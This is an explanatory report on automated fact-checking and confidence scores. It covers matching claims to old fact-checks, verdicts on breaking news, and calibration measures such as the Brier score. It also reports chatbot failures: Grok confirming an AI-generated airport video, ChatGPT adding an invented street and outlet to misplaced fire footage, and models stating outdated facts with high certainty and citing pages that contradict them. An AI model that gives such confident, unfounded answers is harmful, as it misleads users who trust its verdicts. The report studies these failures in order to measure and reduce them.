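The road-permit error was a false match, meaning the old fact-check was unrelated to the new claim. Such errors are embarrassing, but viewers can often see that something has gone wrong. A higher cut-off or a better matching model should remove many false matches.

If nobody has checked a claim, or the search fails to find the fact-check, the system shows nothing. This reduces coverage but doesn't put a wrong verdict on the screen.

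A near match is more dangerous. The old fact-check is real and about the right subject, so the match looks convincing, but the number, date, place or scope of the claim has changed, and the old verdict may no longer apply.

Suppose that in May 2025 a minister says, "Unemployment has fallen over the past year." The rate is 4.6%, down from 5.0% a year earlier, so a fact-checker rates the claim true. In May 2026 the minister repeats the sentence, but the rate has risen to 4.9%. (These figures are invented.) Because the words are identical, the similarity is 1, the highest possible score, so the system shows "True" next to a false claim however high the cut-off is set.

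Small changes of wording can cause the same problem. "Unemployment has fallen among young people" and "Unemployment has not fallen" are both close to the original sentence, but the first has to be checked against different figures and the second reverses the verdict. *CaseFacts* (2026) found this pattern in legal claims, where most contradictory pairs were highly similar. Near matches are probably common in politics, since, according to research cited in *TSVer* (2025), more than a third of check-worthy claims involve numbers.

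The ClaimReview entry often has too little detail to reveal the problem. Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview)* advises publishers to keep the summary of the claim under 75 characters, which leaves little room for the period, the population or the measure. The full article usually gives these details, so a careful system would read it before reusing the verdict. The system could also compare the date of the fact-check with the date of the latest official figures.

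There is no agreed test for when a match is correct. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking and concluded that systems routinely match claims without stating what makes a match correct. It also found no accepted way to specify which period a claim like "unemployment is falling" covers, or which revision of the data should settle it. Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name, doesn't solve this because it doesn't identify the period the speaker meant.

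*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) sensibly instructs a language model not to refute a claim about the current year using only a figure from a different year. The claim may have to stay unresolved. The same caution should apply when the old figure supports the claim. In the example, the system should not reuse the 2025 verdict, but the 2025 fact-check still identifies the table that settles the question. The system could look up the new figure there and give a fresh verdict, which is roughly what a well-prepared human team does.

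### What language models can match

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent test of finding the right fact-check, a competition in which systems searched as many as 272,000 checked claims for ones that matched a social media post. When the post and the claim were in the same language, the best system had a correct match among its top ten results for 96.0% of posts on average (91.6% for English), compared with 81.2% for a simple word search. When the search also covered claims in other languages, the best system reached 85.9%.

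These scores are a better guide to a tool like Gardener than to a fully automatic display. *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) points out that the measure gives the same credit for a match in tenth place as in first. An editor can scan several suggestions, but an automatic display has room for only one. Every post in the test also had a matching fact-check. In a debate, many claims have none, and the system then has to reject even its closest result.

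Ranking the right fact-check first is harder for unfamiliar claims. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) scored systems on a scale where 1 means the right fact-checks always rank first. Their best model scored about 0.98 on a standard test set but 0.64 on new claims from a different period and platform. It ranked the right fact-check first for only about 55% of the new claims, though it had just 1,261 fact-checks to choose from.

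As a second step, a language model can read the closest results and reorder or reject them. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) used this step in matching social media posts to the scientific papers behind them. The step added about 10 points to the ranking score, which ended at 64 out of 100. Matching claims to fact-checks is a different task, but the two-step method is the same.

How well the model rejects bad matches depends heavily on the test. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) gave a small 2024 model 1,000 pairs of claims, half of which matched, and it sorted 96.9% correctly. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used 16,000 pairs from a similarity search. Only 16% were real matches, and even the wrong ones tended to look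 plausible. The best of seven models, all from 2024, had a macro F1 of slightly over 80 out of 100. Newer models would probably do better, although the people who labelled the pairs disagreed fairly often about what counted as a match.

When fewer pairs really match, a larger share of the matches an editor sees will be wrong. Suppose a model is right on 96.9% of matching pairs and 96.9% of non-matching ones. If 160 of 1,000 pairs really match, it accepts about 155 of those and about 26 of the other 840, so about one in seven of the matches it accepts is wrong. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's model missed more real matches than it accepted false ones, so its share of wrong matches might be lower, but the non-matching pairs from a live search may also be harder than the ones in their test.

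Vykopal and colleagues examined 420 errors and found that about 65% came from models treating two statements as a match because they shared a topic. This was especially common when both statements came from the same person, which is a bad sign for debates, where a system will mostly compare a candidate's new claims with their old ones.

### From similarity to probability

To decide whether to show a match, an editor needs the probability that the old verdict applies to the new claim. A similarity score measures how alike the two claims are, but a newsroom could use it to estimate that probability. It would pair several hundred live claims with their closest fact-checks and ask fact-checkers whether each old verdict was right for the new claim as spoken. If 200 pairs scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and the old verdict was right in 124 of them, the verdict for a new match in that range would have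 about a 62% chance of being right, with a sampling error of plus or minus 7 percentage points.

Similarity alone would still give the repeated unemployment claim too high a probability, so the newsroom should include other facts about the pair. A standard method, logistic regression, combines them in a formula such as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(−6 + 8s − 3d))

where p is the probability that the verdict applies, s is the similarity, and d is 1 if newer official figures have come out since the fact-check and 0 if they haven't. The numbers −6, 8 and −3 are invented here, but in practice the method would estimate them from the labelled pairs. With these numbers, two identical sentences have an 88% chance of sharing a verdict if the figures are current and only 27% if they are out of date. The newsroom could add terms for a changed number, a different place or an extra "not".

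Most existing collections of labelled pairs can't be used for this, because their labels don't show whether the earlier verdict applies to the new claim. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga count two claims as a match if the same evidence can settle both, even if the claims contradict each other. For example, they match a claim that the sitcom "Friends" would stay on Netflix in 2019 with a claim that it would leave after 2018. Magomere and colleagues likewise expect a claim and its negation to lead to the same fact-check. These choices are reasonable for a tool that helps a journalist find an article, but a formula fitted to such labels could give a 95% probability to a match whose verdict is the opposite of the right one.

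*FactReview* (2026), which checks claims in scientific papers, comes closer to what a live system needs. It uses similarity only to find candidates, then separately judges whether the two statements make the same claim under the same conditions. A narrower result doesn't count as a match for a broader claim if the missing conditions could change the answer. In an audit of 600 pairs, 96.4% of the matches it accepted were correct, and it found 94.1% of the true matches. Scientific papers usually state their conditions more explicitly than politicians do, so the method would probably do worse on a debate.

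A newsroom would also have to refit the formula for different kinds of events. A presidential candidate may have dozens of relevant fact-checks in the database, while a candidate for mayor may have none, so the closest result will more often be about somebody else's claim. A score of 0.87 that meant a 62% chance of a match in the presidential debates could mean a much lower chance in the mayoral race.

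## Judging breaking news before the evidence arrives

On 31 January 2026, an explosion hit the port of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran. Some headlines mentioned several explosions and an Israeli denial of involvement, while Iranian officials blamed a gas leak. Suppose a viewer had asked a chatbot in the first hour whether Israel had bombed the port. No fact-checker had looked into the claim yet, so the chatbot would have had no published fact-check to match it to. Its language model had finished training before the explosion, so it would have had only the first reports as evidence.

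In breaking news, a system can transcribe a claim perfectly, find every relevant page and still have no basis for calling the claim true or false. The right verdict at that moment is "not enough evidence", and a few hours later it may be "refuted".

### The right verdict depends on the hour

A verdict on breaking news needs to include the time it applies to. Suppose nobody can support the claim "Police have arrested a suspect" at 9:10, but the police confirm it at noon. If a system answers "not enough evidence" at 9:10 with 95% confidence, it estimates a 95% chance that the evidence available then can't settle the claim, so the noon confirmation doesn't make that verdict wrong. The system would estimate the chance that the claim is true separately, and might put it at 60%.

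Calibration on breaking news is hard to measure afterwards. Checking whether a newsroom's verdicts given with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time requires knowing what was online when the system gave them, and news sites rewrite their pages as a story develops. Searching again with a date limit doesn't reliably reproduce the evidence available then, because search engines' date filters still return pages from after the cut-off, according to research cited in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). A newsroom would do better to save the pages behind each verdict when the system gives it.

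Verdicts also go out of date when the facts change. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of the questions could change, for instance when a regulator acts or a company changes its policy, so the researchers labelled every claim as of a stated date. Their annotators, who had no deadline and almost always had pages from vetted sources to read, still labelled 29% of the claims "not enough information". The share is presumably much higher in the first hour of a news event.

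### LiveFact's three cut-off dates

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change their verdicts properly as evidence comes in. They took 737 events from the world section of Google News in November 2025 and searched for coverage of each, finding about 34 items per event. They made three sets of evidence for each event: items published at least three days before the headline's date, items published up to and including that date, and items published up to three days after it.

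OpenAI's o4-mini model then wrote 4,392 claims about the events, split almost evenly between real, fake and ambiguous. The researchers reviewed the claims and decided which label a person could justify from each set of evidence. "Ambiguous" means "not enough evidence".

| Evidence published up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
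| 3 days after the headline | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

With only the earliest evidence, a model should call 3,698 of the 4,392 claims ambiguous, mostly because the events haven't happened yet. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows results for four of them, in percent except for macro F1, which is out of 100. The last row, calculated from the label counts, shows how a model that always answers "ambiguous" would score.

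| Model | Accuracy, earliest evidence | Macro F1, earliest evidence | Accuracy, 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 54.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7 | 33.5 | 69.4 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 30.5 | 33.9 |

A hypothetical model that always answers "ambiguous" would beat all 18 real models on early accuracy. Xu and colleagues warn about this and also report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels. The hypothetical model would score 91 on "ambiguous" and zero on the other two, for an average of 30.5. GPT-5.2 had the highest macro F1 of the 18, at 64.2, so it identified a good number of the claims that the early evidence could settle.

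Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, made the opposite error. Its accuracy of 23.7% means it labelled about 1,041 claims correctly. Even if all of those were ambiguous, it gave a definite verdict on at least 72% of the claims that nobody could have settled. GPT-5.2 did so on at most 23%, by the same arithmetic. Llama's accuracy rose to 69.4% once the evidence was available, so its main problem was giving definite verdicts when evidence was missing.

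Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model when given the latest evidence, but it gave far too many definite verdicts when given the earliest evidence. A newsroom that picked a model by its accuracy on old, settled claims could therefore end up with one that handles breaking news poorly.

Most tests of fact-checking have encouraged models to give a verdict even when evidence is missing, since nearly all the claims in these tests have an answer. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models gave true-or-false labels to about 90% of claims and scored well, although they often failed to abstain when the evidence was missing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) reports that in the second AVeriTeC competition, which used real claims and evidence from the web, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims where the evidence was insufficient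 or conflicting.

LiveFact is better for testing whether a model detects missing evidence than for testing how it would perform in the first hours of a real event. Its earliest evidence comes from before the event, and its next set includes the whole headline date, so those confused hours fall within a single step. By the end of that date, people could settle 2,794 claims, 96% of the number they could settle three days later. Xu and colleagues considered finer steps, but web pages often give only the day of publication.

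The claims are also neater than real rumours. o4-mini wrote the fake ones, and they can have a recognisable style. One fake in *LiveFact*'s November 2025 claims cites "confidential palace sources" for an exact £1.2 million fee. A model might reject such a claim because of how it sounds. The evidence is thin as well, because the researchers kept only headlines, source names and dates, to respect copyright.

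Many of the claims that stay ambiguous are about motives. In *LiveFact*'s data for February 2026, one real claim about the explosion at Bandar Abbas is that a gas leak caused it, according to Iranian officials. A fake one is that Israeli officials claimed responsibility. An ambiguous one is the allegation that Iran meant the explosion to serve as a pretext for tighter security, and three more days of reporting are unlikely to settle it. *LiveFact* gives claims about arrests and claims about secret motives the same label, but a live system should hold the first kind, since the answer is probably coming, and abstain on the second.

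The early evidence supports the real claim about the gas leak only because the claim names its source. Officials did say this, whether or not they were right. If a system drops "according to Iranian officials" when it rewrites the claim, the early evidence may no longer support it.

Xu and colleagues have also released claims for January and February 2026, but their published scores cover only the November 2025 claims and models that existed by December 2025. Current models would probably score higher. It is less clear that they would also be better at withholding judgment, because Qwen3-32B beat the much larger Qwen3-235B on the earliest evidence.

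### Grok and the fake airport video

In June 2025, days after Israel and Iran began exchanging strikes, someone on X posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport and presented it as Tel Aviv's. The video had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok, X's chatbot, 353 times to ask about it, and Grok replied 312 times. DFRLab, a research lab that investigates online disinformation, compared those replies in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*.

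Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Before X showed a correction under the post, 31% of the replies affirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, or 34% counting those that placed the damage at another airport. Some attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack in May, a real but unrelated event. Others located the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that didn't appear in the video.

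A user who asked once had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a false confirmation, and couldn't tell from the reply that other people were getting the opposite answer. xAI, Grok's developer, could have detected the inconsistency by running the question several times before Grok replied.

The correction was a Community Note, a user-written note that X shows under a post if enough other users rate it helpful. It was visible by 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. After that, Grok used the note 67 times to say the video was not authentic, but it still occasionally called the footage real.

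Accurate news made things worse with another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok sometimes called the video real and cited reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. Those reports were evidence that Iran had struck Tel Aviv, but not that this video was footage of the strike. The problem resembles relying on an old fact-check that has good evidence about a slightly different claim. It is probably common in breaking news, because the best fakes show the kind of thing that really is happening.

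Grok did much better on a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies, all of which said it could not verify the claim. That verdict was defensible but perhaps not the best available, because the account that posted the rumour had posted it earlier as an April Fool's joke.

The two cases suggest that Grok was more cautious about a written rumour than about a picture that seemed to show the answer. That is only a guess, since each is a single example and DFRLab noticed them partly because they went viral. The 312 replies are strong evidence of how consistent Grok was on one claim, but very weak evidence of how often it was wrong in general. They also come from Grok as it was in mid-2025.

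### What changes once somebody has checked

Grok's improvement after the Community Note suggests that a chatbot's accuracy on breaking news depends heavily on whether a person has already checked the claim. Full Fact began testing this more systematically in February 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own article on it, and asked again afterwards.

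In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Several involved the war that began when the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral. Grok also mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT placed the same fire in Tel Aviv in October 2024, naming a street and an Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first. Someone without time to check could easily take such detail as a sign of reliability.

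Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 can't be read as an error rate. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover several chatbots. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 involve a picture or video, so the tests show less about spoken or written claims.

Five of the six later entries repeat an error from before publication. If Full Fact retested everything, most of the errors had been corrected by then. For example, all the chatbots that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window stopped doing so. Two Gemini models still called an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, even though the third Gemini model and Grok found and used the fact-check. Grok also still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

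OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer channel rather than the ChatGPT most people use, and that the questions contained links to posts instead of the images themselves. The second point matters because a chatbot that can't open a link may be guessing about a picture it hasn't processed. But it is only a partial defence, because the chatbot should then say it can't see the picture.

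Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google retested them only after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when fact-checks were already online. The retest may show that the public version of Gemini uses fact-checks well, but it can't show how that version would have answered before the fact-checks existed.

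The Iran war also provides an example of fact-checkers working fast enough to inform an AI's answers. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, published 92 fact-checks and reports between the first day of the war and the ceasefire on 8 April. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counts how often Grok cited Factnameh in replies to users. Grok cited it three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire, the total was 560 citations in 17 languages, nearly two thirds of them from the first two days of the war.

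Many of them concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff on the first day. Posts falsely claimed that footage of the school came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh began checking within hours and traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited that work. A chatbot that called every unconfirmed video fake would have been wrong about this footage, and one that said it couldn't verify the footage would have been right only until Factnameh published its findings.

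ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh. Its figures don't show how many of those replies were right, or how often Grok answered similar questions without finding a fact-check. They are still evidence that a chatbot can pick up a fact-check very quickly if the fact-check's publisher allows it. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

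### Copied reports and conflicting sources

Until a fact-check exists, a system has to weigh the reports it can find. Counting them is dangerous when news sites have copied one another, and a short calculation shows how much this can distort a confidence score. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies them:

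new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 0.25, and each report has a strength of 3. Six independent reports raise the odds to 0.25 × 3⁶, or about 182, which is a probability of over 99%. If all six copied the same original, the system should multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 0.75 and a probability of 43%. A system that misses the copying would assign a probability of over 99% to a claim that is more likely false than true.

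*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on counting by weighting evidence for quality. A language model classifies each item as supporting or refuting the claim and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. The scores cover how directly the item addresses the claim, whether the names, dates, places and numbers fit, how reliable the source seems, and how much the item adds beyond repeating a rumour. CoVer averages the four scores for each item, adds up the averages on each side and picks the side with the larger total. It then discards weak items and uses the model to check whether the rest establish the claim.

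Weighting helps most when the copies look unreliable. If six respectable sites repeat the same wrong report and each scores 0.6, their total of 3.6 outweighs a single correct police statement scoring 0.9. CoVer's final check should reject support that only quotes a rumour, but the model can't easily spot this if the articles don't say where the story came from. A safer system would trace each report to its origin, such as a news agency or a witness's post, and count each origin once.

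Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on 33,686 posts from X where Community Notes writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading, and it was right on 86.0%. But 81.5% of those posts were labelled "refuted", so answering "refuted" every time would score nearly as well. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on refuted and supported posts, was only 64.5%, while always answering "refuted" would score 50%. If the test had the same mix of labels as the full collection, the two accuracy figures imply that CoVer correctly classified about 99% of refuted posts but only about 30% of supported ones.

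CoVer's design explains some of this. It answers "refuted" when the two sides tie or the evidence is insufficient. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid endorsing unsupported posts, which makes sense for a system that warns users about misleading ones. But on breaking news it would label many true claims "refuted" because they were new. Genuine footage like that from Minab could get the same label until somebody traced it.

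Sources sometimes seem to conflict because they address different parts of a claim. "Israel bombed the port of Bandar Abbas" contains one claim about an explosion and another about who caused it. Reporters can usually confirm the explosion long before its cause. A system that assesses the sentence as a whole can mistake twenty reports of an explosion for twenty reports of an Israeli attack. If it split the claim, it could support the first part and withhold judgment on the second.

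### Old knowledge against new evidence

When sources conflict, a language model also draws on what it learned in training, which is out of date for anything that has changed since then. The model may still give that knowledge more weight than a page it has just retrieved.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collects 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, by which time the newest model it tested had finished training. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna had to say whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, and the question gave the date as 8 August 2026. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the false claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

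Such errors were fairly rare. Luna answered 93.5% of direct questions about the changed facts correctly with web search, not counting those it declined, and 23.3% without it. But in its normal search mode, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases and relied on the short extracts shown under each search result. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model set-ups the same search results, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This doesn't prove that skipping the page caused the errors, since models may skip it more often on certain kinds of question.

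A more direct comparison used 50 claims about footballers and other athletes. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the researchers put the page straight into its prompt. GPT-oss-20b made 11 errors on 47 claims when it had to find the page, and one on 50 when it was given the page. A live system could do the same by fetching the top pages and giving the model their full text, but it has little time to do so.

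A link to a source isn't much protection against this kind of error. When models gave an outdated answer to a direct question that asked for a source, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer. Viewers who trusted the answer because it had a link, without clicking it, would have missed the mistake.

Some models gave the old answer even when the prompt included the correct page. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer each layer favours. Walters and colleagues did this for footballers who had changed clubs, using prompts that also stated the old club as a fact, much as an outdated claim would. When either of two models answered wrongly, the new club was ahead in some earlier layers, but the old one overtook it in the last layers. In the third model, the old club stayed ahead. The new evidence therefore had some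 effect, but too little to change the answer.

This may also explain one of Full Fact's stranger results. Grok had wrongly attributed a quotation to Zohran Mamdani, and corrected the error after the fact-check came out. But the corrected answer included the false claim that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He had taken office only that January, so Grok may have combined a new article with outdated information.

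How strongly a model should hold on to its knowledge depends on whether that knowledge or the evidence is right, and models differ greatly in how well they can tell. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, to judge claims several times without evidence. They treated a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. Then they showed it accurate evidence if its verdict was wrong, or deliberately altered evidence if its verdict was right.

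DeepSeek-V3 had the best balance between accepting accurate evidence and resisting false evidence, but accurate evidence corrected only 41% of its confident errors, compared with 67% of the errors it had been unsure about. When it was confidently right, it resisted false evidence 72% of the time, compared with only 30% for Llama3-8B. Confident errors are a particular problem for calibration because the model gives the same wrong verdict when asked again, which makes the verdict look reliable.

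Sun and colleagues also tested claims about news events from after the models' training, all of which the models had got wrong without evidence. After reading an accurate report, Llama3-8B was still wrong on 2.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 73.6%, which suggests that Gemini tended to reject reports of events it had no record of. Every claim in this part of the test was true, so a model that accepted every report would have scored perfectly. Llama's weak resistance to altered evidence suggests that it was close to doing that, so its low error rate doesn't necessarily make it the better choice for breaking news. To choose a model for live use, a newsroom would have to test it on true reports of new events, false ones, and some that nobody could yet settle.

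## How a confidence score is produced and tested

An AI system can display "95%" next to any verdict, even if its confidence scores are inaccurate. To check whether the scores match how often the system is right, researchers have to collect a few hundred of its past verdicts, establish which were correct, and compare the results with the confidence the system gave at the time. They usually summarise that comparison with two measures, the expected calibration error and the Brier score.

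### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error, a tester groups the verdicts by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

expected calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of verdicts in a group, and N is the total number of verdicts. Suppose a system has given 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence.

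| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 |

The system's expected calibration error is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.06, so its confidence is off by 6 percentage points on average. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each of the 60 verdicts given with 95% confidence really had a 95% chance of being right, nine or more would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

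The Brier score needs no groups. For each verdict, the tester takes the stated probability p that it is right and the outcome o, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

A right verdict at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, which is 361 times as much. For the 100 verdicts, the score is

(51 × 0.0025 + 9 × 0.9025 + 28 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.1665

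or about 0.167. Nearly half of that comes from the nine wrong verdicts at 95%.

The system got 79 of its 100 verdicts right. If it had printed 79% beside every one, its expected calibration error would have been zero, though the scores would have been useless to an editor. Its Brier score would have been 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659, slightly better than the real system's. The real scores contain information, because the verdicts at 95% were right more often than those at 70%, but the overconfidence cancels out the benefit. Correcting the overconfidence by printing 85% wherever the system now prints 95% would reduce the expected calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.1605.

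A system that always states its average accuracy, a, as its confidence has a Brier score of a × (1 − a), so any real set of confidence scores should achieve a lower one. A Brier score of 0.15 is good for a system that is right 70% of the time, since constant confidence would give 0.21, but poor for one that is right 90% of the time, since constant confidence would give 0.09.

### The probabilities of the model's words

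A language model writes by calculating a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. When it has to give a verdict, it might assign 72% to "refuted", 18% to "supported" and the rest to other words. A developer can use the 72% as a confidence score. For an answer of several words, developers usually multiply the probabilities and take the nth root, where n is the number of words, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Three words with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 give (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95)^(1/3), or about 0.88.

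Getting confidence from word probabilities adds almost no time, because the model has to calculate them anyway, but many commercial models don't provide them. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting confidence from three models. Word probabilities were available only for Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Llama 3's word probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence it stated in words.

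Word probabilities also become less useful when a model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, as most current models do. After a paragraph arguing that a claim is false, "refuted" is the obvious next word, so its probability can be close to 100% even if the argument is weak.

### A number the model states

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot and takes a fraction of a second. The number it gives is ordinary generated text, though, and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

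Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for such numbers on PopQA, a test of mostly obscure factual questions. The model got slightly under half of the answers right. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.172 and a Brier score of 0.218, not much better than the score of about 0.25 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to include a scoring rule, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The expected calibration error fell to 0.104 and the Brier score to 0.186. Because changing the prompt noticeably changed the model's confidence, a newsroom that edits its prompt has to test the scores again.

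*Beyond Benchmarks*, a study published by the fact-checking company Lenz in July 2026, tested five leading models on 997 claims submitted by Lenz's users. Each model could search the web, and for each claim it chose one of five verdicts ranging from "True" to "False" and rated its certainty from 1 to 10. The models rated their certainty at 9 or 10 for 76% of their answers, but all five chose the same verdict on only 37% of the claims.

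Lenz had no correct verdicts to check the models' answers against, so the study doesn't measure calibration. But the disagreements set an upper limit on accuracy. If only four of the five models agree on a claim, at least one is wrong; if only three agree, at least two are; and if no more than two agree, at least three are. Across all 997 claims, at least 1,130 of the 4,985 answers were wrong, or 23%. The models' average certainty was 9.0 out of 10. If a 9 means a 90% chance of being right, they were overconfident by at least 13 percentage points.

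That calculation counts "Mostly True" as an error when the right verdict is "True". If a verdict one step away also counts as right, the disagreements prove only about 2% of the answers wrong, and the models could be well calibrated.

The same confidence score doesn't mean the same thing from different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its certainty at 10 on 69% of claims, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 18%. (Claude Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5 on 142 claims for which Fable returned no valid answer.) The five models agreed more on their verdicts (0.77) than on their certainty (0.44), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini also gave 24 answers the lowest rating, 1, but never used 2 to 7. All 24 were unqualified verdicts of "True" or "False", so Gemini may have used 1 to mean complete certainty. If so, a newsroom that relied on those ratings would have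 thrown out 24 of Gemini's most certain verdicts.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to run the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and use the share of runs that agree as the score. If eight runs out of ten give "refuted", the score is 80%. Ten runs need about ten times as much computing as one, and take about ten times as long unless they run in parallel.

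If each run had an independent 31% chance of judging that the fake airport video in DFRLab's study was real, at least two of five runs would disagree 84% of the time. But comparing runs can't catch confident errors like those in Sun and colleagues' tests, because a model that makes the same mistake in every run gets a score of 100%.

Asking several different models should expose more errors, since their training differs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the lowest certainty score among the five models was a good predictor of whether they would disagree. Their verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3% of the 451 claims where every model gave a 9 or 10, and on 54% of the 149 claims where at least one gave a 6 or lower. But models that search the same web can all find the same wrong article, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. The system also has to wait for the slowest model.

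### Agreement among pieces of evidence

A system can instead base its confidence on the evidence. A small model compares the claim with each passage and estimates how likely the passage is to support it, contradict it or do neither. The score depends on how strongly the passages support or contradict the claim and how far they agree. LiveFC could do a simple version of this by keeping its vote count. The comparisons usually take a fraction of a second, because the model is small and the system has already found the passages.

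The weakness is that passages can agree with one another even when they are false or about the wrong person. News sites copy the same false report. If a candidate mentions a local councillor called John Smith, the system might retrieve a dozen pages about a better-known John Smith. Those pages will be consistent and well sourced, so the score will be high.

### R2VC's calibrator

A calibrator is a small statistical model that turns these signals into a probability. It is fitted to claims whose correct verdicts are known, because the signals can't be treated as probabilities until someone has checked them against outcomes. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a system built this way and reports its results with and without the calibrator.

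R2VC retrieves 24 paragraphs from Wikipedia. A fairly small language model produces 16 answers, each based on a random selection of the paragraphs, and a second model scores how well the paragraphs support them. Seven signals then go into the calibrator:

- the average log-probability of the answer's words
- the second model's score for the evidence
- the share of the 16 answers that gave the same verdict
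- the number of paragraphs used
- the length of the explanation
- whether the second model's verdict matches the first's
- whether the answer cites the paragraphs that best support the claim

The calibrator combines the signals by logistic regression, with one weight for each. Dixit and Pandey fitted the weights on 10,000 examples from VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia. They kept these examples separate from the ones used to train the language model. A model usually does better on examples it was trained on, so a calibrator fitted to those would be overconfident.

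They then tested the system on FEVER, another collection of claims based on Wikipedia.

| System on FEVER | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2VC | 84.7% | 0.013 | 0.083 | 0.130 |
| R2VC without calibrator | 77.5% | 0.031 | 0.161 | 0.174 |

The last column is a × (1 − a), where a is the accuracy. Without the calibrator, R2VC's scores were hardly more informative than a constant, although the expected calibration error was low, at 0.031. The calibrator helped mainly by separating right verdicts from wrong ones. It also raised accuracy, because R2VC uses the calibrated scores to choose among its 16 answers and to decide when to answer "uncertain".

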